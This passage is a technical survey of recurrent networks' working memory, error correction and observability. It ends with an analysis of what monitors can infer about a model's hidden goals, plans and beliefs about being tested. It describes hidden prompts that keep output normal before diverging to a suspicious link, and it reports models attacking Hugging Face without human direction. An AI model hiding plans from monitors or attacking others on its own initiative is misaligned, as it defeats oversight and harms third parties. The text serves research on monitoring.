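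This memory also requires exact weights. Each unit influences the other with a weight of −1. If both weights were −0.99, the difference between the units would halve every 69 time units, and every stored value would slowly drift to the middle. If both were −1.01, the difference would grow until the state reached (1, 0) or (0, 1), and only one bit of the original value would remain.

Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem about dynamical systems to show that this gradual loss is typical. If the weights change by a small enough amount, an attracting line or ring remains close to the original one. The network still corrects errors that move the state off it, but the stored value drifts along it at a speed proportional to the change in the weights. They also added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights of a six-neuron model of a fruit fly's sense of direction. The model's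 ring of resting points broke up into 2 to 12 isolated points, half of them stable, and a stored direction would then drift to one of the stable points.

Trained networks can come close to eliminating drift. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) studied networks trained to remember a target for a later eye movement, and the remaining drift had a maximum speed of only about $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$.

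### Why an exact affine tracker cannot correct itself

Parity and similar quantities take only a few values, so attractors could in principle protect them from drift. But Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that many recurrent language-model layers cannot provide this protection, because their updates are affine.

Their proof concerns a network that tracks a finite set of symbolic states, such as even and odd, and represents each state $g$ by a fixed vector $c_g$. Some input sequences leave every symbolic state as it was. In the parity task, two ones in a row do this. An exact tracker must return each $c_g$ to itself after such a state-preserving sequence $s$. Since a series of affine updates is itself affine, the combined effect of the sequence is

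$$F_s(h) = A_s h + b_s, \qquad F_s(c_g) = c_g \quad \text{for every } g.$$

Subtracting this equation for two symbolic states cancels $b_s$:

$$A_s\,(c_g - c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}.$$

The differences $c_g - c_{g'}$ span a subspace $U$, which contains the directions that separate one symbolic state from another. The matrix $A_s$ leaves every vector in $U$ unchanged, so if an error $\delta$ in $U$ is present before the sequence, exactly the same error is present afterwards:

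$$F_s(c_g + \delta) = c_g + \delta.$$

A one-dimensional example shows the conflict. Suppose $+1$ and $-1$ represent the two parities, and the combined update must keep $+1$ fixed and halve any error around it. The only affine map that does this is $h \mapsto (h+1)/2$, which sends $-1$ to 0 and so damages the other stored value. The function $\tanh(2h)$ avoids the conflict because its slope varies. The slope is about 0.17 at both stable fixed points, where the cell corrects errors, and 2 at the midpoint, where the cell pushes states apart.

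The matrices may depend on the inputs, so the theorem also applies to Mamba and to forms of linear attention such as Gated DeltaNet. Chung and colleagues extend it to networks that use several vectors for the same symbolic state, as long as each symbolic state has a different average vector. The theorem does not directly cover a stack of layers, because their combined update may not be affine.

### From neutrality to a time of failure

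An exact affine tracker would never fail without outside disturbances, but training produces only an approximate one. Let $\eta_j$ be the error that the approximation adds within $U$ during the $j$-th repetition of a state-preserving sequence. Since the exact part of the update removes none of the earlier error, Chung and colleagues obtain

$$e_U(t) = e_U(0) + \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} \eta_j.$$

This formula omits error that starts outside $U$ and enters it. That error can add to the drift, but it cannot act as a correction, because error inside $U$ does not affect the part of the state outside $U$.

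If the added errors have a nonzero average $\bar\eta$, the total grows linearly. To predict when the network will fail, Chung and colleagues compare two distances as they appear to the readout. $R$ is the average distance between a hidden state and the mean of all hidden states with the same symbolic state, and $M$ is the smallest distance between two such means. While $R/M$ is below one half, a hidden state at the average distance is still closest to its own mean. The ratio reaches one half after roughly

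$$T_{\text{cross}} \approx \frac{M}{2\,\lVert W_{\text{out}}\bar\eta\rVert}$$

repetitions, where $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix of the readout. For example, if $M = 1$ and each repetition adds a drift of 0.001, this happens after 500 repetitions. Errors of the same size that were independent and averaged zero would take about 250,000 repetitions to reach a typical size of one half, since their sum grows only with the square root of $t$. How long an affine tracker lasts therefore depends strongly on whether its small errors point in a consistent direction.

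### Tracking beyond the training length

Chung and colleagues tested networks on three tasks: parity, counting modulo six, and tracking the arrangement of three objects as they are repeatedly rearranged. The third task has six possible states, and the result depends on the order of the moves. Training began with sequences of two steps, and the length doubled whenever accuracy was high enough, up to 60 steps.

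The table gives the longest task, up to 1,000 steps, on which accuracy was at least 90 per cent. Each cell shows the best of 81 training runs, first for one recurrent layer and then for two. "Failed" means the network did not learn even the 60-step task.

| Model | Parity | Counting modulo six | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | failed / 60 | failed / 60 | failed / failed |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | failed / 60 |
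| Mamba with negative factors | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | failed / 100 | failed / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated network | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| tanh network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

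The token-gated network controls its memory with a gate that depends only on the current input, so its update is affine in the hidden state. The state-gated network's gate also depends on the hidden state, which makes its update non-affine. Kimi Delta Attention had the same results as Gated DeltaNet. An ordinary transformer trained the same way never got past 60 steps on any task.

Several affine models reached 1,000 steps on parity despite the theorem. Parity tolerates errors unusually well. An affine tracker can reverse the sign of an error each time it reads a 1 without changing the error's size, and the answer stays correct as long as the error is smaller than half the distance between the two states. If a network spaces its states evenly around a circle, the tolerable error is the radius for two states but only half the radius for six.

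The token-gated network's 1,000 steps on arrangements are a more surprising exception. That result came from a two-layer stack, which the theorem does not strictly cover. It was also not reliably reproduced, as three random starts with the same settings averaged 467 steps with a standard deviation of 462. The tanh and state-gated networks reached 1,000 steps from every start on all three tasks.

Measurements on the arrangement task support the accumulated-error explanation. In the token-gated network and in Mamba with negative factors, most of the spread among hidden states initially lay outside $U$. Near the length at which each model failed, the spread inside $U$ overtook the spread outside it. In the tanh and state-gated networks, the spread inside $U$ remained small compared with the distance between symbolic states.

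Across 107 runs that learned this task, the step at which $R/M$ crossed one half predicted the greatest successful length well, with a correlation of 0.87 between their logarithms. The trained readouts typically failed somewhat later, when $R/M$ was close to 1. This is a weaker test of the theory than it seems, because overlapping hidden states are hard for any readout to distinguish, so the two quantities would be related whatever caused the overlap. Chung and colleagues could not check the formula for $T_{\text{cross}}$, because the drift $\bar\eta$ cannot be recovered from a trained model.

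*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) offers a different explanation for failures on long sequences, proposing that networks trained on short sequences, always from a zero state, never learn to handle many of the hidden states that long sequences produce. Its remedy, State Passing, starts training sequences from the final states of earlier ones. Both explanations could apply to the same network, since accumulated drift can carry it into unfamiliar states. Training on such states may reduce the drift or improve the readout, but an exact affine tracker still cannot correct errors inside $U$.

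A nonlinear update does not guarantee success either. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that recurrence let models track states over considerably longer sequences than they were trained on, and that extra passes at test time helped further, but accuracy still approached chance on much longer sequences.

### General decay and selective correction

To test directly whether networks correct errors, Chung and colleagues ran each one-layer network twice on the same arrangement sequence and added a little noise to the hidden state at step 20 of one run. They then measured how much of the difference remained at the greatest length the network could handle, or at step 60 if it had failed the task.

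| Model | Step | Remaining share of the injected error |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 0.26 |
| Mamba-3 | 60 | 0.94 |
| Mamba with negative factors | 100 | 0.47 |
| Token-gated network | 500 | $4 \times 10^{11}$ |
| tanh network | 1,000 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| State-gated network | 1,000 | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |

Mamba removed about three quarters of the error, but it had not learned the task. Its decay factors shrink everything in the hidden state, including the differences between stored values. Suppose it stores two values as $+1$ and $-1$, with an error of 0.2. Ten steps with a factor of 0.9 reduce the values to $\pm 0.35$ and the error to 0.07. The error is still one tenth of the distance between the values, so they are no easier to tell apart. If new noise of a fixed size arrives at each step, the values become harder to tell apart as the distance between them shrinks.

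A network that decays everywhere can therefore pass the two-copy test even though it retains no information from long ago. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková show in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* that the hidden states of such a network cluster by recent inputs even before training.

Selective correction, as in the tanh cell, shrinks the error while keeping the stored values apart. To distinguish it from general decay, an engineer has to measure the distance between stored values as well as the error. The token-gated network could succeed for 500 steps while its injected error grew by about 6 per cent per step because the distances between its symbolic states also grew, so the error took a long time to become comparable to them.

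The tanh network succeeded with injected noise that had a standard deviation of only 0.01, but it could not recover from every disturbance. A push large enough to move it to another symbolic state would leave it wrong at every later step, because in all three tasks two different symbolic states always stay different from each other when they receive the same inputs. As with the flipped bit, the dynamics would then stabilise the wrong value.

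Only some nonlinear functions make selective correction possible. On the arrangement task, one-layer networks reached 1,000 steps with tanh, with ReLU and with three functions based on maxima, minima or sorting pairs of numbers. Networks whose only nonlinearity rescaled the whole vector did not learn the task. Chung and colleagues' intuition, which they do not prove, is that such rescaling treats the directions in $U$ almost alike and so acts much like an affine map. They tried only one configuration for each rescaling function, but ran a full search for tanh.

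Developers still have a practical reason to accept affine updates, which is that they can be processed in parallel. Two affine updates combine into one, so a computer can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and process 1,000 steps in about ten rounds. State-dependent updates don't allow this exact shortcut. Chung and colleagues suggest combining affine layers with attention or nonlinear layers, or using newer methods for training nonlinear networks in parallel.

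### Position and context in one network

A network may have to store a continuous value and a discrete one together. In *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference*, Low, Giocomo and Williams (2023) trained networks of 248 ReLU units to follow a position around a circular track and remember which of two contexts was active. They wanted to explain why neurons in a navigation area of the mouse brain sometimes switch between different maps of the same track.

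Each network received its starting position once, then only its velocity. The context changed every 50 steps on average, and a two-step cue marked each change. Low and colleagues gradually lengthened the training sequences from 1 step to 600, and found this schedule necessary.

The trained networks always reported the right context, but after 300 steps their position estimates were off by 8.1 degrees on average. This difference is partly due to the task, because new cues regularly overwrote the stored context, but no input ever corrected the position, just as none corrected the service robot's.

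The dynamics explain the rest of the contrast. The hidden states formed two rings, one for each context, and position along a ring represented position on the track. In one network, Low and colleagues set the inputs to zero, found 988 approximate resting points and calculated the Jacobian at each. About 60 per cent lay on the rings. At these points, the largest eigenvalue was close to 1 and its eigenvector pointed along the ring, so the network neither removed nor amplified a small error in position. The other resting points lay between the rings and were unstable, with eigenvalues above 1 in the direction from one ring to the other. They form a boundary, like the zero point of the tanh cell, and the state moves away from it towards one of the rings.

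The rings were also nearly parallel, so roughly the same shift led from any position on one ring to the same position on the other. A cue can therefore change the context in a single step without disturbing the position. The position readout required only that matching points on the two rings produce the same output, a condition that many less regular arrangements would also have met. Networks trained with up to ten contexts formed one aligned ring for each.

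A fault that pushed the network's state slightly along a ring would permanently change the stored position. A push towards the other ring would fade if it stopped short of the unstable points. If it went past them, the network would settle on the other ring and hold nearly the right position but the wrong context until the next cue arrived.

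## What an outside monitor can infer from outputs, records and activations

When a fault pushes a network's state past the boundary between two attractors, the state settles on the wrong value and then looks like any correctly stored one. An outside monitor has to infer what the network holds, and how much it can infer depends on its access to outputs, records and activations.

| Access | What a monitor can determine | What defeats it |
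|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Differences between states that eventually affect the outputs | Units with no path to the output, or a record that ends too early |
| Inputs, outputs and weights | The exact hidden state, by replay | An unknown starting state, a truncated log, unrecorded random draws or faults, cost |
| Some activations | The recorded units, and sometimes others | Unrecorded units that could explain the same recordings in several ways |
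| The whole hidden state | Every number in it | Not knowing what the numbers mean or which of them the network uses |

### Telling states apart by their outputs

Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out what the outputs can reveal for networks of the form

$$h_t = \sigma(A h_{t-1} + B x_t), \qquad y_t = C h_t,$$

where $\sigma$ applies a function such as tanh to each unit. Their tester knows the weights and may send any inputs, but sees only the outputs and does not know the current hidden state. Two states are indistinguishable if every possible input sequence produces the same outputs from both. The network is observable if no two different states are indistinguishable. A monitor with less knowledge or control than this tester cannot do better.

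They prove that the network is observable exactly when

$$\ker A \cap \ker C = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad O_c(A, C) = 0.$$

The first condition excludes differences between states that the readout misses now and $A$ erases before the next step. The second requires that $O_c$, the largest group of units that the readout ignores and that send signals only to one another, be empty.

Two units are enough to violate it:

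$$p_t = \tanh(0.5\,p_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad q_t = \tanh(p_{t-1} + 0.5\,q_{t-1} + 2x_t), \qquad y_t = p_t.$$

The second unit receives signals from the first but sends none back, and the readout does not use it. States that differ only in $q$ therefore always produce the same outputs, whatever inputs the tester sends. Adding a connection from $q$ to $p$ with a weight of 0.001 would make the network observable. But changing $q$ from −1 to 1 would then shift the argument of the first tanh by only 0.002, which would rarely change an output rounded to two decimals.

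The theorem needs two assumptions. The inputs must reach every unit, and no two units may have input weights that are equal or opposite. The function $\sigma$ must also be nonlinear in a strong sense, which tanh satisfies and ReLU does not, since doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. This fits Sun and colleagues' result that an outsider must measure at least half the units of a ReLU network.

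Nonlinearity helps a tester because effects that cancel under one input may not cancel under another. Suppose two units have the updates $\tanh(p_{t-1} + x_t)$ and $\tanh(q_{t-1} + 2x_t)$, and the readout shows only their difference, $p_t - q_t$. From the states (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), the output stays at 0 while the input is zero, so someone who only watches cannot tell the states apart. A single input of 1 produces an output of −0.20 from the first state and −0.08 from the second. Without the tanh, both outputs would be −1, and no input could separate the states.

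A tester who chooses the inputs can therefore learn more than someone who only watches, but each test input also changes the network's state. To try several inputs from the same state, the tester needs copies of the network in that state. Whoever runs the software can easily make these copies, but someone who only reads its logs cannot.

The length of observation also matters. In *Observability of discrete-time recurrent neural networks coupled with linear systems*, Albertini and Dai Pra call two states indistinguishable in $d$ steps if their outputs agree up to step $d$ for every input sequence. Their longer paper, *Recurrent neural networks coupled with linear systems*, includes a procedure for finding all indistinguishable pairs. For a purely nonlinear network, this amounts to marking the units that the readout uses, then every unit that feeds a marked one, and repeating until there are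 no new units to mark. A monitor cannot infer the states of the unmarked units from any output.

### Language models with hidden prompts

In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024), Liu, Soatto and colleagues apply observability to language models, and they know of no earlier study that did so. They treat the window of the last $c$ tokens as the model's state. At each step, the window drops its oldest token and adds the one the model has just produced.

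Their first theorem shows that a monitor who reads the output knows the last $t$ entries of the current window after $t$ steps, and the entire window after $c$ steps, where $c$ is the window length. This follows because those entries are the tokens the monitor has read. A monitor who has also seen the prompt knows the window from the start. One who missed the prompt of a model with a window of 100,000 tokens must wait until the model has written 100,000 more. The theorem assumes that the model picks each token deterministically, but the result also holds under random sampling, since the sampled token appears in the output.

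According to the second theorem, the state of a model that feeds vectors back to itself instead of words may be neither observable nor reconstructible. Read literally, this conflicts with the first theorem, whose proof works for any deterministic feedback, including vectors, provided the monitor sees what the model feeds back. The second theorem holds if the monitor sees less than that, such as only the printed words. Its proof shows only that such a model exists, by constructing one whose visible output never changes. It doesn't establish how much a realistic model that feeds back vectors would reveal.

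The experiments add a hidden slot in front of the window, like the system prompts that companies place before a user's text. Liu and colleagues distinguish four types of model by what the slot contains:

1. a fixed word;
2. a fixed vector, in the experiments the average of ten random words' vectors;
3. a memory that the model overwrites at each step with a blend of its $m$ highest-scoring candidates for the next word;
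4. a running average of such blends.

The monitor does not know the slot's content for the first two types. For the memory types, it knows the starting content but not $m$, which ranges from 1 to 20. The researchers gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B ordinary sentences as user prompts, always took the most likely next word, and compared the resulting texts for up to 100 tokens. The table gives the largest share of hidden alternatives that led to identical text.

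| Hidden slot | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word | 35% | 20% |
| Fixed vector | 70% | 15% |
| Memory of the last step | about 80% | about 30% |

The running average was not observable either. In one example with GPT-2 and the one-step memory, every $m$ from 3 to 19 produced the same text.

A hidden prompt breaks observability because the text shows only which word scored highest at each step. Different hidden prompts almost always gave different scores, but the highest-scoring word was often the same. A monitor who receives the scores as well as the words could therefore distinguish many prompts that produce identical text.

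Active testing also helps here. For GPT-2 with 1,000 possible hidden words, Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to find a user prompt that makes the outputs differ as much as possible. This prompt reduced the largest indistinguishable group to about 1 per cent. It was a vector rather than typed text, so finding and using it requires access to the model's internals. The method also worked for hidden vectors, but less well for the two memory types.

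A long run of normal output doesn't rule out a later change. The researchers optimised hidden vectors so that a model's text first matched its text under a harmless prompt and then diverged. In one example, LLaMA-2-7B's answer to a question about the dangers of language models opened with the same sentence as under the harmless prompt, but then directed the reader to a suspicious link. Finding such a vector took less than ten minutes on older consumer graphics cards. In the terms of Albertini and Dai Pra, the two hidden prompts are indistinguishable in $d$ steps but not in $d + 1$.

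Whether the first theorem covers a newer design depends on what the design carries from one token to the next. The theorem still covers a looped transformer that carries only its printed text, although a monitor cannot get the states inside the loop from the text alone. It does not cover Coconut, which feeds back vectors that it never prints. It also does not cover a model with Gated DeltaNet layers, because the model's running memory can depend on text that dropped out of the window long ago. The last $c$ tokens therefore do not determine the state of a Gated DeltaNet model, and a monitor needs the complete transcript and the weights.

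### Where a replay has to start

A monitor that has the weights and inputs can sometimes recover the values of units that the outputs never reveal. In the two-unit network, the output gives $p$ at every step, so the monitor can guess any starting value for $q$ and run the second update from there. The error in $q$ at least halves with each step, so a starting guess of 0 leads to an error of less than 0.001 after ten steps. A truncated log of ten steps is therefore enough to estimate $q$ this accurately, even though the network is not observable.

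If the second unit's weight on itself were 2 instead of 0.5, it would behave like the cell with two resting points. A monitor that guessed the wrong sign for the unit's state could then stay wrong for as long as the inputs were weak, and it could not detect the error from the outputs or from a longer log of weak inputs.

Random draws inside the network cause a similar difficulty. Huginn's loop erases most differences between its random starts, so a replay with fresh noise should come close to the original state by the last pass, but not in the first few. Reproducing those early states requires the original noise or the seed that generated it.

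Occasional snapshots of the hidden state would solve several of these problems. The monitor could start from the latest snapshot, so it would not need the earlier log and the replay would take less computation. A snapshot also captures the effects of earlier faults, which a replay from the beginning would miss.

### Recording some of the units

Neuroscientists usually can't replay a brain, and they can record only a small fraction of its neurons. They often train a recurrent network to reproduce the recordings and then study that network instead. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on simulated networks whose true mechanism they knew.

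Researchers studied two networks that add up an input signal over time. One is a line attractor, which holds the total along a line of resting points. The other is a feedforward chain, which passes activity from stage to stage until it leaves at the end. The researchers recorded 5 per cent of the units in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both were line attractors, including the one fitted to the feedforward chain. In each model, the slowest direction decayed more than 64 times as slowly as the next slowest. Earlier studies had treated a factor of two as a sign of a line attractor.

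Qian and colleagues derive the error that arises when a model is fitted to recordings from only part of a noise-driven chain. The last recorded unit gets its signal from an unrecorded neighbour. Because neighbouring units in a long chain change slowly and have similar activity, the fitted model replaces the missing signal with a connection from the last recorded unit to itself. As the chain gets longer, the weight of that connection approaches 1, and the fitted model becomes a line attractor.

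The mistake would matter to anyone who wants to know how long an error lasts. A push along a line attractor changes the stored value permanently, whereas the effect of a push to the chain passes through and disappears. Recordings of undisturbed activity do not settle which will happen. Qian and colleagues suggest disturbing the units directly, which is another case where active testing provides information that observation alone does not.

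The fitted models mostly err by finding false attractors rather than missing real ones. When the true network was a line attractor, the fitted model found one. False attractors also appeared in fits to nonlinear networks, with several fitting methods, and adding units to stand in for the unrecorded ones did not prevent them.

Knowing a network's wiring can help a great deal. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish circuit. An unconstrained model largely missed the connections from one group of neurons to another and relied on false connections within the second group. When the researchers specified which connections between the groups existed, but not their strengths, the fitted model recovered both the signs and the pattern of strengths. An engineer monitoring an artificial network usually has its weights, which are more informative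 than the wiring alone.

*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) describes an idealised observer who knows the exact equations and how each recorded neuron relates to the hidden variables. If extremely few neurons are recorded, even this observer's reconstructions of the hidden dynamics can vary widely from one sample of neurons to another.

### Decoding the whole hidden state

A monitor who has recorded every number in the hidden state can distinguish that state from every other, so observability is no longer a problem. The monitor still has to decode the state, which means working out what the numbers represent.

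Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, tried decoding and steering methods on two recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV. For steering, they averaged the difference in activations between examples with and without some behaviour, then added that difference while the model ran. In Mamba this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. They also calculated such a difference for the recurrent state itself. Ordinary steering repeats the addition at every generated token, but the recurrence carries a change to the state forward, so changing RWKV's state once, just before its answer, was enough to make it tell a story in French instead of English.

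To test decoding from activations, researchers trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise correct answers on easy "Alice" questions. They then applied it to hard "Bob" questions, where the model's own answers were wrong. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 means guessing. The best probe averaged 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in the transformer, so activations still carried information about the right answer when the output was wrong.

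These probes read the vector passed between layers at the current token, not the recurrent state carried from one token to the next. The steering experiment shows that the recurrent state can affect the output, but Paulo and colleagues leave decoding it to future work.

What a monitor reads from an activation can depend heavily on the decoder. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, used two decoders to read Huginn's states while it solved small arithmetic problems such as $(9+8)\times 2$. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to an intermediate state, while the coda lens first passes the state through Huginn's two closing layers. After the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave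 words such as "answer".

Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate results in 67 problems that Huginn had solved. If the model works step by step, the intermediate number should become readable before the final one. Instead, both numbers rose quickly in the rankings during the first few passes. The researchers found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning but did not rule it out, because their tools might have missed it. Wang and Reid later found that the logit lens ranks Huginn's actual next word first at 15 to 25 per cent of positions throughout the loop, so the states are only weakly readable at every depth.

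A model can also compose an answer without any readable intermediate steps. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a looped model with 30 million parameters to follow chains of up to ten invented facts. Longer chains took more passes, as expected of step-by-step work, but the intermediate facts were not readable through the output layer on any pass. The correct answer appeared abruptly, with its lead over the best alternative growing by about 6 to 10 logits (the model's raw scores) in a single pass. A monitor who used only the output layer to read the model's state would see the answer but not the intermediate facts.

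Other models are easier to interpret. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) examines Coconut and a related design called CODI, which reason in a few vectors before they answer. The researchers could find a complete correct solution in those vectors for 65 to 93 per cent of the school arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly.

That search requires the solution in advance, which a monitor usually does not have. They therefore developed a second method that proposes a calculation for each vector, changes the numbers in the prompt and checks whether the decoded result changes accordingly. It found a verified solution for most correct answers but for only a minority of wrong ones, so it works worst on the cases that matter most to a monitor. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) also does not need a known solution. Its method decodes the states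 of two large models while they process meaningless filler tokens, then uses another language model to pick the hidden intermediate result from a noisy list of 50 candidate words.

### What can be decoded and what the network uses

Information can be readable from a hidden state without affecting what the network does next. Whether it has an effect matters to a monitor who wants to predict or change the network's behaviour, and testing this requires an intervention.

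*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared Coconut and CODI with a control model that had fixed extra tokens in place of the fed-back vectors. Earlier researchers had interpreted Coconut's vectors as a search through several paths at once. The control showed the same pattern without recurrence, and it matched the correct intermediate results in arithmetic more often than CODI did. Such patterns therefore do not show that the recurrence performs the search or the calculation.

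The researchers then removed the vectors or extra tokens altogether.

| Model | Following links, intact | Vectors removed | Arithmetic, intact | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the link-following task, Coconut's vectors contained the apparent search, but the model could solve the task without them. It did need them for arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe likewise found that the vectors were rarely necessary on logic tasks, so they looked for solutions only in arithmetic. Removing a vector tests whether the model can solve the task without it, but doesn't show whether the model uses the vector when it is present. Aswal and colleagues tested for influence by replacing single states and found that it varied in degree.

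Probes can mislead in both directions, and a failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) made sets of ten arithmetic questions that were identical except for one digit, so any difference between a model's final states within a set must come from that digit. A probe that compared the states within each set identified the digit about 80 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A probe applied to one question at a time was right 12 to 27 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, and at most 52 per cent after training on 45,000 questions.

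A probe may succeed only because the state retains information from the prompt. Even an irrelevant number or a colour word left a trace in the final state, and a probe may be able to recover anything that can be calculated from the prompt's numbers, whether or not the model calculated it. Merin therefore varies several inputs together and checks whether the candidate value is more than a mixture of copies of those inputs. A separate test replaces only the part of the state that represents the value.

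Merin validated this replacement test on an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-7B, with prompts that ask for the capital of the country where a given city lies. The model never writes the country's name. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could identify the country in 92 to 100 per cent of cases from layer 12 on, but replacing the state there did not change the answer to another country's capital. The model instead used the country at a different position, where it was also readable. Replacing the whole state at that position changed the answer, and replacing only the country's part changed it in 79 percentage points more cases than replacing a random part.

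In the looped model Ouro, Merin found a faint signal of an intermediate sum that the model had not written out. This signal made up less than 1 per cent of the variation left after removing copies and the answer. Replacing it changed the model's answer in 4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random replacement. This effect is too small to establish that Ouro uses the sum.

A monitor can make useful predictions from information in a network's activations even if the network does not use that information. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on Ouro's states during the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. On logic puzzles, the probe scored 0.758 at distinguishing reasoning that would end correctly from reasoning that would not, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens.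 The probe may have been partly detecting how hard each question was, but when comparing two answers to the same question, it also picked the correct one 74 per cent of the time.

None of Kirin's attempts to improve the model's answers with this signal worked, including steering along the directions the probe uses. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens of text predicted success about as well as the probe. A monitor with the transcript would therefore have gained little from access to the hidden state for that prediction.

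## Goals, plans and other safety-relevant variables: the argument and the replies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitoring becomes harder when a variable that matters for safety, such as a plan, stays in the hidden state for a long time before it affects any output. The limits of observability then lead to an argument with three premises:

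1. The monitor judges from a limited record.
2. A safety-relevant variable can differ between two runs that leave the same record.
3. That variable can affect what the network does later.

The conclusion is that the monitor cannot tell the two runs apart until a difference in behaviour enters the record.

Suppose the truck's network also steers, and the routes to the two depots are the same for the first four hours. A monitor that receives the truck's temperature and position cannot detect a flipped destination bit until the truck takes the wrong turn, because both values of the bit produce the same readings before then.

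A version of the argument covers records that differ slightly or at random. Let $P_0(r)$ be the probability of the record $r$ when the variable has a safe value, and $P_1(r)$ its probability when the value is unsafe. The distance between them is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_r \lvert P_0(r) - P_1(r)\rvert,$$

which is 0 if the probabilities are equal and 1 if no record can occur in both cases. The chance of an alarm can differ between the two cases by at most $d$, so every monitor satisfies

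$$\text{miss rate} + \text{false-alarm rate} \ge 1 - d.$$

A monitor that catches 90 per cent of unsafe runs also raises an alarm on 90 per cent of safe runs if $d = 0$, and on at least 80 per cent of them if $d = 0.1$.

### Four variables

Whether the argument applies to a variable depends on what the inputs reveal about it.

| Variable | Do the inputs fix it? | Do later inputs keep reporting it? |
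|---|---|---|
| A goal acquired in training | No, it is in the weights | No |
| A plan | Yes, unless a random draw selects it | Only once the network acts on it |
| A belief about being tested | Yes, together with the weights | Usually, because clues keep arriving |
| A remembered instruction | Yes, when it arrives | Only if the network can reread it |

A goal stored in a model's weights is the same in every run. A monitor therefore has to distinguish between two models that training could have produced, which behave alike on every input so far but differently on some later one. Even the developer, who has the weights, may not know which one training produced.

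A plan is easier to trace if the network derives it from its inputs rather than from an unrecorded random draw, because the same inputs then lead to the same plan.

A network's belief about whether it is being tested is an estimate of something in the world. An artificial detail in a simulated office is evidence of a test, and the network may find more such details as it works. If a test reproduces real use perfectly, the inputs contain no evidence about whether it is a test, and the network can only rely on what it learned in training.

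An instruction that arrives only once is like the truck's destination. After it leaves the context, the model depends on what its recurrent layers have kept, and later inputs may not reveal a mistake in what they kept.

### Can replay supply the missing variable?

Barring faults, two runs with the same weights, inputs and random draws have the same hidden state, so no plan or belief can differ between them. The premise that a variable can differ while the record stays the same is therefore false for a developer who logs everything.

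But replay produces thousands of numbers per token, and the monitor still needs a rule that turns them into a statement such as "the model intends to switch off the log". The argument can therefore rely on a weaker premise, that the monitor may be unable to work out the variable with the methods and time it has, even if the record determines it. For frontier language models, this practical limit probably matters more than missing information.

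An incident in July 2026 illustrates the gap between recovering a model's hidden states and understanding them. Several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without human direction. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports the policy analyst Peter Wildeford's view that investigators had few ways to reconstruct the attack other than reading the models' written reasoning. OpenAI had the weights and could in principle have recomputed the hidden states from adequate logs, but people can't read hidden states the way they can read text.

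In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues distinguish auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Replay is most useful for investigations, which involve relatively few transcripts and allow more time. Outside evaluators often lack the access that replay requires. Apollo Research, for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of them.

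### Reading the state directly

Another reply is to give the monitor the activations themselves, so the premise that it sees only a limited record no longer holds. The monitor then depends on its decoder, and so far researchers have tested decoders mostly on simple content such as numbers and country names.

To train a probe to recognise deceptive plans, researchers need examples in which they know the model has one. They can create examples by instructing a model to deceive, but a plan that arises without instruction may be represented differently in the network.

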